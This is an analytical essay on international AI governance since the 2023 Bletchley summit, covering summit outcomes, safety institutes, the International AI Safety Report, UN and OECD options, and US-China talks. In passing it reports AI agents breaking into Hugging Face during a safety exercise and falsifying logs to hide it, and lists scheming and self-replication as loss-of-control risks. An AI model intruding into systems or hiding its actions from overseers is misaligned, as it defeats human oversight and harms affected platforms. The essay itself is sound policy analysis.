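This division of labour depended on the other forums keeping to the older harms. The introduction lists the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, the OECD, GPAI and the Council of Europe as work on "other risks and harms". That description was fair when the government first published the introduction on 25 September, because the G7's public draft named no particular dangers. By the government's last update to the page on 31 October, the G7 had released a code that covered weapons and self-copying models.

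The five objectives also overlapped with work under way.

| Objective | Existing work | What the summit could add |
|---|---|---|
| A shared understanding of frontier risks and the need for action | The OECD's expert group on AI futures | A statement by governments, including China's |
| A process for international collaboration on frontier safety | The Hiroshima AI Process | A process open to countries outside the G7 |
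| Measures that individual organisations should take | The G7's draft code, published three days after the objectives | Published policies from named companies |
| Joint research, including tests of capabilities and new standards | GPAI projects and international standards bodies | Tests by governments |
| A showcase of how safe AI can be used for good | UN and G20 work on development | Little |

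The overlap was greatest for the third objective, since the G7 was writing a code on the same subject. The British government still obtained safety policies from companies before the G7 finished. On 27 October it published an overview of safety practices, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their policies, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). This let outsiders compare the companies' promises. But these were essentially the same companies that had made commitments to the White House in July, so the British request did not extend the promises to new developers.

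### How much was new

In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called the Bletchley Declaration the first international statement about the nature of these risks. This is true only in a narrow sense, because the G7 code had listed many of the same risks two days earlier, though as matters for developers to test and without agreement on how serious they were. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They also recognised "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is closer to loss of control than anything in the G7 code. The Declaration is otherwise less specific than the code. It singles out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation but describes no particular weapon or test.

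The summit's membership was newer than its subject, though China had already agreed to texts on AI with Western governments. It accepted the G20 principles in 2019, and *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that all 193 UNESCO members adopted the organisation's recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Neither agreement singled out the most capable models.

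China's presence also brought in views from outside the G7. Two Chinese speakers stressed opposite sides of one of the hardest questions about frontier models, whether to release them openly. Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology, wanted developing countries to have a stronger voice and called for AI technologies to be available under open-source terms. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who chaired a session on unpredictable advances, reported his group's fear that people would misuse large models that anyone could download. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* recorded both remarks.

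Staff from OpenAI and DeepMind had already helped the OECD's expert group in 2018 and 2019, and Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023. The summit was the first to bring the heads of such companies together with leaders and ministers from several continents to discuss the risks.

The British government organised the summit quickly, but not meaningfully faster than the G7 produced its code of conduct. The summit took place 147 days after it was announced. The G7 finished its code, which was more detailed than the summit's declaration, 163 days after its leaders' request. Leaving the EU gave Britain more freedom over its own laws, but the summit did not make any. France, Germany, Italy and the EU itself took part in the G7's work, so EU membership evidently did not prevent a quick voluntary agreement.

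### Objections and the government's replies

*The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), from the British think tank Chatham House, reports that some critics complained in June about adding another process to an "already crowded landscape". The UK government responded in September by listing the UN, the OECD, GPAI, the Council of Europe, the G7 and the G20, and promising that the summit would build on their work with practical next steps. Chatham House accepted that the focus on frontier risks was distinct but saw a need for co-ordination, especially with GPAI. Even with a distinct focus, the summit added to governments' work, since in October 2023 several had to prepare for Bletchley while finishing the G7 code and negotiating the Council of Europe's treaty.

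*AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) presents an open letter to Sunak from more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International, Mozilla and large trade union federations. They objected to the summit's emphasis on "remote 'existential risks'" when people were already losing jobs and loans because of algorithms. Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wanted near-term problems to be treated as urgently as frontier risks (*Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment*, 2023).

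The government replied that it did not mean to minimise these harms, which it was addressing at home and in other forums. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, acknowledged that some experts thought humanity would never lose control of AI, and said nobody needed to lose sleep over that risk yet. He argued that leaders should act anyway, because the consequences would be serious and many of the biggest developers had warned of the risk themselves.

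His argument justifies work on frontier risks, but it does not show that others were handling the older harms well. Less than three months after the summit, Britain threatened not to sign the Council of Europe's treaty if it applied to companies.

The government did not keep strictly to its own division of subjects. On 30 October, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, spoke at a series of public events around the summit. In *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, she said the summit would also help with misinformation, deepfakes and global inequalities, although her department had assigned misinformation to other forums. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, reported that some delegates also warned against neglecting older harms such as bias, disinformation and lost jobs. Few delegates denied that these mattered, but they disagreed about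 how to deal with them. Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank that had advised the British government on the summit, so his generally favourable account is partly a judgement on his own organisation's work.

The limit of about 100 participants caused a related dispute. Signatories of the open letter called the summit a "closed door event" in which companies were helping to write the rules for their own products. The government's introduction defended the limit as a way to keep the discussion focused, while Clifford blamed the small venue, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. About 150 representatives came, though the two figures may not cover the same people. For everyone else, the government held four official events beforehand with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and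 the trade body techUK, as well as question sessions on social media. These let people put their views to officials but did not allow a trade union to reply to a company executive at Bletchley.

Governments of poorer countries attended, including those of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, but researchers and campaigners from poorer countries were scarcer. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, attributed this partly to late invitations. Participants from outside government learned a month or less before the meeting that they could attend, while a British visa took three weeks on average and travel money was hard to find. Hall and Ray also thought that countries might unite more easily over vague long-term dangers than over disputes about copyright or elections, which would make the narrow agenda a convenient choice.

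The government pointed to AI for Development, a programme in which Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others would spend £80 million, mainly on work with innovators and institutions in Africa. The money could help a Kenyan laboratory develop its own AI, but a place at the summit would have let its researchers comment on the risks from AI developed by others.

The invitation to China divided Sunak's party. The Independent reported that Liz Truss, his predecessor, attacked it, and that other Conservatives wanted China kept out. Sunak replied that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. After the summit he claimed that China's signature had proved the doubters wrong. The signature did show that China would agree to a text, but it is much weaker evidence that China would share test results or restrain its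 developers, because neither was part of the Declaration.

### What the Declaration asks of other forums

The Declaration mentions existing forums five times. Its signatories welcome the forums' work, promise to act "through existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", and intend to keep them involved in a global dialogue. But they never name the OECD, the G7, the G20, GPAI or the Council of Europe, or assign any of them a task. The only initiative they name as a means of future action is their own series of AI Safety Summits.

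The governments at the summit agreed on an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing national policies to match. They also promised to support an international network of research on frontier safety, which would work partly through existing forums but had no lead organisation, budget or starting date. Like the G7 leaders in May, they could easily have set a task and a deadline, for instance by asking the OECD for a report on methods of testing models.

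Membership probably explains some of this vagueness. Of the five forums, China belonged only to the G20. Any task given to the OECD would have gone to an organisation where China had no vote and whose work it had been reluctant to endorse in 2019. A general phrase about existing forums let each government think of the ones it belonged to.

The signatories borrowed from the G20 without naming it. Their list of issues to address, which includes human rights, transparency, bias and data protection, closely follows the one that G20 leaders had adopted in New Delhi less than two months earlier. Their call for a "pro-innovation" approach also follows the G20 text. China, India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia had already accepted this wording, which made it a safe choice for the parts of the Declaration that were not about frontier AI.

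The Lowy Institute dismissed the Declaration as "a rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes" and no advance on the UNESCO recommendation or the OECD principles. The criticism is right that the Declaration created no new institutional mechanisms, but it is too harsh on the content, because the 2019 OECD principles contained nothing about catastrophic harm from the most capable models.

Officials discussed the other forums more concretely than the Declaration suggests. In the Chair's Summary, the UK government names the OECD's expert group on AI futures and its Policy Observatory as sources of evidence, and mentions GPAI's December meeting and the Council of Europe's treaty. It also records that participants expected the G7 code to become a baseline for leading developers. But the UK issued the summary alone, as chair, and the other governments had not agreed to its wording. Like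 the Declaration, the summary assigns no tasks to other forums.

### The testing institute

The summit's clearest additions came from outside the Declaration. Sunak had said on 26 October that only the companies developing AI were testing its safety, and that governments should not let them mark "their own homework". He slightly overstated the first point, because companies had invited a few outside researchers to test their models. But none of the five forums could itself examine a model.

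Britain set up the AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test new models and study their risks. It was meant to have a way to evaluate the next generation of models in time for their release in 2024. Sunak preferred this to early regulation because he doubted that governments could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. The institute's remit was wider than the summit's main agenda, covering bias and misinformation as well as loss of control.

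The institute was British, however, so other governments would see its results only if Britain shared them. The United States announced its own institute on 1 November, the day before Britain formally launched its own. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) took the American announcement as a sign that Washington did not want to cede leadership to London. The American think tank CSIS saw less of a conflict. Its *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* said the American institute would turn an existing guide to risk management into technical guidance for federal agencies, while the British one would focus on research and share its findings.

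### The scientific report

All the countries present also welcomed a report on the state of the science of frontier AI, which Sunak had proposed a week earlier. He modelled it on the climate panel, as Canada and France had done with their plan for what became GPAI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the writing group of leading academics, which would be advised by a panel of experts from the participating countries. The advisory panel let governments comment without having to approve the findings line by line.

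However, the first report depended on a single government to commission it. Ministers at Bletchley noted that the report might complement the work of GPAI, the OECD and the UN's advisory body, but they did not settle how to divide the subject among the four.

### The statement on testing

On the second day a smaller group of governments and companies discussed testing, and the UK government published the result as *Safety Testing* (2023). The governments were those of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with the EU. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

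Participants at the UK summit agreed on the need to assess the risks of frontier models before and after release, with particular attention to national security, public safety and serious harm to society. Governments recognised their "increasing role" in ensuring external evaluation of models developed in their countries. They planned to invest in their own testing capacity, work towards shared methods and, when it was safe to do so, share results with countries where a model would be released. Kenya, for example, might have received a warning about an American model, but it had no right to one.

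Accounts of the agreement tended to overstate how many governments had joined it or how firmly they had committed. The published statement lists ten countries and the EU, but Cuéllar wrote that 28 governments, including China's, had joined the commitment to tests before release. Hall and Ray reported that Wu attended closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, so China may have been present for some of the discussion without joining the agreement. The Chair's Summary refers to an agreement on "state-led testing", but the statement mostly records what the governments planned or recognised, according to their circumstances. They did not decide which models needed a test, what result would count as a failure, or whether a government could stop a release.

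The list of participants also weakens the case for a global summit. Seven of the ten countries were the G7 members, and all ten had been founding members of GPAI. The same governments could have invited the same companies to a meeting of either forum. Sunak presented the agreement as building on the Hiroshima process and GPAI. But neither forum had led these governments to plan their own tests. The summit gave them an occasion and a deadline for doing so, and the new British institute gave them a starting point for the testing.

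During the two days, some participants suggested that the voluntary commitments would eventually need legal force. Others wanted governments to presume that a model above a certain capability level was dangerous until its developer proved it safe, or to begin testing models during training. The participants adopted none of these proposals but agreed to return to them at the summits in South Korea and France.

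## Four ways to connect a summit series to the standing forums

The governments at Bletchley agreed to hold more summits but did not decide how the series should relate to the forums already working on AI. They could keep the meetings separate, use them to give work to other organisations, move them into the OECD or the United Nations, or create permanent bodies of their own. Researchers had begun to debate a more general version of this choice before the first summit.

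### One organisation or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of trade, labour and environmental agreements. Governance is centralised when one organisation has authority over a subject, as the World Trade Organization (WTO) largely does over trade, and fragmented when several organisations with different members and rules share the subject, as in environmental policy. Most real arrangements fall between the two.

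A central organisation has more influence than a group of smaller ones. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking WTO rules. A central organisation is also cheaper to attend and can plan ahead for a whole field. Many smaller organisations, however, can start work sooner and try different methods, and the arrangement would collapse only if all of them failed at once.

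Forum shopping, one of four problems that recur in this debate, means taking a question to whichever organisation is likely to give the preferred answer. When the UN Conference on Trade and Development took up intellectual property, developed countries pushed the subject towards the World Intellectual Property Organization and later the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Powerful states have the most success with this tactic, though it can also move a subject out of a deadlocked forum.

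Governments have duplicated effort in environmental policy by signing hundreds of overlapping agreements. Each has its own meetings and reports, and poorer countries struggle to keep up. Companies have a similar problem with AI. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) found that firms were unsure which of the many principles, frameworks and standards to follow. Google's charitable arm paid for the report, and Google would gain from simpler rules.

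Slowness is the main drawback of bringing everyone into one negotiation. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986 with far more at stake, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree to a cut of 38 per cent.

Finally, governments may create a weak central body that is hard to change or replace. Cihon and colleagues called a badly designed central body "a fate worse than fragmentation". The International Labour Organization had great difficulty in the 1990s changing who took part in its work and how it made rules. An ineffective AI organisation could also block a better one, because governments could reject any new proposal on the grounds that an organisation for AI already existed.

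Cihon and colleagues also described a trade-off between the number of members and the strictness of the rules. Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement on climate change so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval. An AI summit faces the same trade-off with the United States and China, which would be harder to persuade to join a stronger organisation. Cihon and colleagues recommended watching the existing organisations for a time to see whether they contradicted one another, co-ordinated their work and filled gaps without prompting.

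Later writers mostly expected many organisations to remain. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, thought a set of overlapping institutions more likely than a single one. Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI Governance: Barriers and Pathways Forward*, argued that rivalry between states made a new central body unrealistic, and that governments should strengthen existing bodies and co-ordinate them better. According to Guey and colleagues, Geith and colleagues (2025) examined more than a hundred AI institutions and found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of functions. The weak division of functions is a problem for defenders of fragmentation, because overlapping bodies are easier to justify when they do different things.

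### A separate summit on frontier risk

The UK government's plan for 2023 comes closest to this design. The summit would deal with misuse and loss of control, and other forums would deal with the rest. This division could last only if later hosts accepted a fixed agenda, but the series had no charter or permanent secretariat to hold them to one, so each host chose its own subjects.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, South Korea put innovation and inclusion on the agenda alongside safety. The summit still went further than Bletchley on frontier risk, because it produced more specific commitments about when a developer should stop. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels.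 The promises were voluntary, and the companies set the levels themselves.

The larger change came in Paris in February 2025. France organised the AI Action Summit around work, culture, innovation, AI in the public interest, trust and global governance. About 60 countries, including China and India, supported the final statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The British government complained that the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Britain had started the series, and it refused to sign this third declaration partly because the subject it cared about most had become less prominent.

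India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, continued in this direction. Its three general themes were people, planet and progress, and one of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI.

Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*, the Swiss priorities are using AI to drive prosperity for all and ensuring that its use is trustworthy, responsible and safe. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* gives the motto as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and the expected cost as about 6 million Swiss francs. The government's delegate is Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of CERN, the European physics laboratory. The second priority could cover dangerous models, but Switzerland has not promised them a particular share of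 the programme.

The summit series therefore focused mainly on frontier risk for only one meeting. Frontier risk stayed on the agenda afterwards, as the Seoul promises show, but it competed with a growing number of other subjects.

Events in 2026 then revived interest in a meeting about safety. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The agents had been taking part in a safety exercise. On 22 September, the Dutch government published a call by the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory tests of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Norway and Finland led the call, and 32 states had signed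 it by the time of a UN summit in Barbados that November.

The United Nations and Barbados held that meeting, the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, outside the main series. HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported beforehand that the organisers expected about 150 participants, including the heads of AI safety institutes, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. The organisers planned no negotiated text and left out military uses. In a video message to the meeting, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security. He wanted companies to accept its principles as a condition of market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

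Governments and the UN can evidently still organise a meeting on frontier risk within months when events alarm them. But these initiatives suggest that the main summit series no longer met the need for such meetings. Separate safety meetings that depend on a recent accident will tend to come after the damage, whereas the UK wanted regular discussion before models became much more capable.

### The case for a wider agenda

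Defenders of the wider agenda point out that most countries have no frontier developers but could still be harmed by frontier models. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, made this argument before the Bridgetown summit. Citing the *World Development Report 2026*, he noted that high-income countries had 500 incident response teams and low-income countries had six. If someone used an AI model to attack hospitals in several countries at once, a poor country might have nobody who could get its hospitals working again. Most summit programmes would list money and training for incident response teams under development, but this support would also reduce the harm from misuse.

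A wider agenda also gives governments a reason to take part. A minister from a country with little computing power may see no benefit in attending a summit about dangers that a few foreign companies are creating, especially if the solution might restrict access to those companies' models. The minister is more likely to support common tests if the summit also offers computing power, or models that work in local languages.

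The older bodies have put little emphasis on closing the global gap in AI. Guey and colleagues scored 15 institutions and texts on this emphasis, from zero to two. None of the eight led by Western or like-minded governments scored above one, and Bletchley scored zero. The UN bodies, the African Union's strategy and China's initiatives all scored two. The scores depend on the team's reading of each text, and most of the team work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

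China is already competing for the support of developing countries. In July 2026 it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai and 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes it as an initiative to provide infrastructure and build skills in the Global South. Guey and colleagues borrow the term "competitive regime creation" for when dissatisfied states set up new institutions to contest the rules of old ones. A summit that offered developing countries only warnings would give them more reason to turn to WAICO.

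These arguments justify widening the agenda somewhat, but not without limit. Incident response belongs on an agenda about misuse, while the future of the creative industries, however important, can be discussed elsewhere with little loss. Leaders also have limited time together, and a broad programme lets them avoid the hard question of when a developer should withhold a model. Brad Smith, president of Microsoft, which sells AI and would benefit from its faster spread, argued at Bridgetown that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety and that it needed to spread more quickly, especially in the Global South.

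The Bridgetown organisers held a separate roundtable on access, inclusion and linguistic diversity while keeping AI safety as the subject of the summit. This shows that a host can respond to developing countries' concerns without turning the whole meeting into a general AI conference.

### A summit that gives work to other organisations

In this design, leaders at one summit decide what they need, name an organisation to produce it and set a deadline. The next summit reviews the result. No single author is associated with the idea, but governments have used it. For example, in 2023 the G7 asked ministers to work with the OECD and GPAI, and it had a code of conduct five months later.

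Cihon and colleagues give a larger-scale example, the UN climate conferences, where governments have often prompted other organisations to reduce greenhouse gas emissions within their own fields. They also suggest asking the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, or the board of UN agency heads, to regularly review whether AI institutions are working against each other. A summit could assign this review without creating a new body.

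Reporting AI incidents would be another suitable task. At a meeting of the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted systems to report and classify incidents accurately and quickly, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The OECD already has definitions and a monitor that relies on press reports. Leaders in Geneva could ask the OECD to draft a common reporting form within six months and let governments test the form before the following summit.

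How far China took part would depend on the organisation chosen. Chinese officials could refuse an OECD form because they had no vote on it. China belongs to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for technical standards in communications, so they would have fewer grounds to refuse an ITU form. But the ITU would have to satisfy many more governments, and the work might take longer. A summit could have OECD staff prepare a draft and a UN agency take comments from everyone else, but this would add another round of negotiation.

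The summit series has barely tried this design. The Bletchley Declaration gave no forum a task, and the interest governments showed in thresholds at Seoul led to a useful OECD survey but no agreed standard. Switzerland has scheduled the 2027 summit back to back with the ITU's annual AI for Good conference and wants to establish "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue. Holding both events in the same city will reduce travel for some delegates, but it does not commit the ITU to any work for the summit.

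Even a clear task can take time and change along the way. The G7's reporting system opened almost a year after ministers asked for it, and its second version targeted smaller firms, which rarely develop the most dangerous models. An organisation will interpret a task in light of its members and mandate, so governments at a summit that wanted work on frontier risk would have to specify this in the request and check the result.

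This arrangement still has an advantage over a declaration, because once an organisation has assigned staff and published a timetable, the work can continue even if the next host has other interests. The G7's reporting system has survived several changes of chair in this way.

### Moving the series into the OECD or the UN

Proposals for a central AI organisation predate the summits. Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organisation in 2018, and a group that included Cihon, Maas and Kemp recommended specialised, centralised agencies to a UN panel a year later. For the summits, centralisation would mean an existing organisation taking over the agenda, preparations and follow-up from the annual host.

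GPAI's merger with the OECD in 2024 is the closest precedent. It ended one case of duplication and gave the work a more secure budget, but it also gave governments the power to block reports. If the summit series followed GPAI into the OECD, it would get staff who already knew the subject. But it would lose its clearest advantage over the G7, because China would have no vote and probably little interest in attending.

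The UN can include almost every country. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN's advisory body had recommended both eleven months earlier. More than 170 countries took part in the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). That was about six times as many as had signed the Bletchley Declaration. The meeting coincided with the ITU's conference and its exhibition hall full of vendors, according to Capelouto's *Token diplomacy* (2026), so many people in the building had come for other purposes.

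Frontier risk was prominent in UN discussions in 2026, despite the institution's size. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reported that the UN's scientific panel called the Hugging Face break-in "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing human control. At the Security Council meeting, Bengio named catastrophic misuse and loss of control among the main threats. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also raised both dangers and proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December.

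António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, went further in Bridgetown. He called on governments to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with independent and credible oversight, and to complete it in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Gill had said before the summit that the framework would give countries a structure for building their own safety institutions, and would not be a treaty or a regulation. It is hard to judge how strong the independent oversight of such a loose framework would be. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for it.

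The UN took about 22 months to get from its advisory body's recommendation to the first Global Dialogue, whereas the UK prepared the Bletchley summit in less than five. The longer process produced a mandate from the General Assembly, which no summit has had, but frontier developers released several generations of models while governments negotiated it.

American policy is a more serious obstacle. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump, speaking in China in November 2026, opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. A UN framework could proceed without the United States, but American companies train many of the most capable models. If UN members weakened the framework to bring Washington in, they would repeat the bargain negotiators made over the Paris Agreement. China set up WAICO alongside the UN's work rather than within it.

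Absorbing the summit series into the UN would therefore risk entrenching a weak body. If the UN's framework proved ineffective, governments that disliked stricter rules could still insist that the UN was the only legitimate place to discuss them. For now the UN and the summit series continue side by side, which duplicates some work. The next Global Dialogue is due in May 2027 and the Geneva summit in June, so delegations must prepare for two large AI meetings within about two months. Countries with only a few officials who understand AI may have little time for other AI work that spring.

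### A summit with its own permanent bodies

The Bletchley summit left behind two projects that could continue even if a host lost interest: a scientific report and government institutes for testing models. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) proposed a treaty that would make the institutes much stronger. Any developer that used more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model would need audits of the model, its security against theft and the company's risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

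Computing power is attractive as a threshold because officials can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do, and because few companies supply the necessary chips. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single calculations. President Biden's executive order, which Trump later revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousand-fold range, so they would cover very different numbers of developers. Governments would also have to revise the threshold often, because better algorithms let developers achieve the same result with less computing power.

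#### The International AI Safety Report

The report that governments welcomed at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Bengio has chaired all three. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the British AI Safety Institute published the first full edition, and people from 33 countries contributed to it.

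The report covers malicious use, including cyber-attacks and biological weapons, as well as malfunctions and wider effects on society. It also lists capabilities that could contribute to a loss of control, such as scheming, recognising a test, and replicating and adapting without help. It notes that experts disagree, and that some think losing control could lead to "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". France was preparing a much broader summit when the first full edition appeared, but the report still covered only general-purpose AI and its risks. It is the clearest example of a Bletchley project keeping its original subject as the summit series broadened.

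The report does not bind anyone, and it has depended on British support. It also now overlaps with the work of the UN panel, which has a wider membership and a firmer mandate. Bengio's role in both may help prevent contradictions, but it is not a reason for governments to have two assessments. One sensible division, which governments have not agreed on, would be for the older report to follow the technical evidence closely and for the UN panel to address what that evidence means for countries that build no frontier models.

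#### The network of institutes

By early 2025 the UK, the United States, Japan, Singapore, France, Canada and the EU had set up safety institutes or similar bodies. In November 2024, representatives of nine national governments and the European Commission met in San Francisco to launch an international network. The founding members included Kenya but not China.

Guey and colleagues rated the network's membership the narrowest of the 15 bodies and texts they compared, and classed shared values as its condition of entry. They gave it three out of five for formal organisation, one point more than the Bletchley summit. The summit series had thus produced a more durable body than itself by accepting a narrower membership.

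In December 2025 the members renamed the network of AI safety institutes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British institute had already replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", and its American counterpart had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names suited governments that associated AI safety with regulation, and helped keep the United States in the network. They do not mean that the institutes stopped testing for misuse or loss of control. But a network for measurement is further from the body that Scholefield and colleagues wanted, which would decide when a risk was unacceptable and order a developer to stop.

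The state of the science supports some of this caution. The British institute has acknowledged that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A slight change in a question's wording can alter a model's score, and nobody can list every way a model might cause harm. Righetti, as reported by Scholefield and colleagues, adds that low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. A model that cannot answer hard questions about pathogens is unlikely to help much with a biological attack, but one that answers them well may still be unable to guide a novice through the laboratory work. Miotti and Wasil draw a different conclusion from the uncertainty and would make developers prove that their models are safe. Companies, rather than the public, would then bear the consequences of weak tests, though the requirement might also stop many harmless models.

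Permanent bodies can act quickly as long as they only test and advise. The UK announced and launched its institute within a week in 2023 because it needed no other government's consent. A power to pause foreign companies would require a treaty, and the Council of Europe's treaty is still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature. China would also have to decide whether to let a network founded without it inspect Chinese laboratories. A more realistic step would be joint tests with Chinese researchers on a few dangers both sides want to avoid, before anyone discussed a common authority.

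### The dialogue between the United States and China

In 2026 the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, began to discuss frontier risk with each other, outside all of these designs. Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning talks, according to Asia Times. The prospects looked poor that summer, and Brookings titled a briefing of 11 August *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), but the governments announced an agreement after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September.

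The two sides described the agreement slightly differently. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a communication channel for incidents, with the next exchange by November. The Chinese government called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and put the next exchange in November, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not adopt it, Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. The different names matter little if officials agree on what counts as an incident.

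They had not publicly done so by mid-November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents, and that he expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

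The practical difficulties are considerable. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. If an experimental agent at an American company entered a Chinese hospital's computers and the company told nobody, Washington could not warn Beijing. The company might hesitate to report the incident if doing so revealed how its model worked. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) had argued in June that neither government had an institutional structure that combined the technical skills to evaluate models with authority over national security.

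In November, after Trump and Xi met again in China, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military action on its own (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). The understanding covers a subject the summits and civilian forums mostly left out. But VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks, so its exact terms are unclear.

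The dialogue is between the United States and China, the right two governments for some of the most urgent problems, and they agreed to it about nine weeks after the first report. But a warning that one gives the other may not reach countries such as Kenya or the UK, and either leader can let the channel lapse if relations worsen. Brookings, which runs its own long-standing dialogue with Tsinghua University, argued that bilateral talks and global institutions need to overlap. For example, a common definition of an incident would help the two powers decide when to use their channel and help other countries decide when to ask for information.

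### China, speed and frontier risk

The table compares the four designs with the bilateral dialogue on the evidence up to early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Can it include China? | Can it act quickly? | Did it keep frontier risk on the agenda? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate frontier summit | Yes, as at Bletchley | Yes, for declarations and voluntary promises | Strongly in 2023 and partly in 2024; much less in Paris and New Delhi |
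| Summit that gives work to others | Yes at the summit; for the work itself, only if the chosen body includes China | Sometimes; it depends on the body and the task | Largely untested in the summit series |
| Absorption into the OECD | No, under present membership | Fairly quickly for reports and revisions | Partly, through expert work and the 2024 principles |
| Absorption into the UN | Yes | Slowly for new institutions; faster for meetings | Yes in 2026, after serious incidents |
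| Summit with permanent bodies | The scientific report can; the institute network has not | Yes for tests and advice, no for binding powers | Yes, more steadily than the summits themselves |
| US–China dialogue | Yes | Yes, for an announcement; its operation is unproven | Yes, so far |

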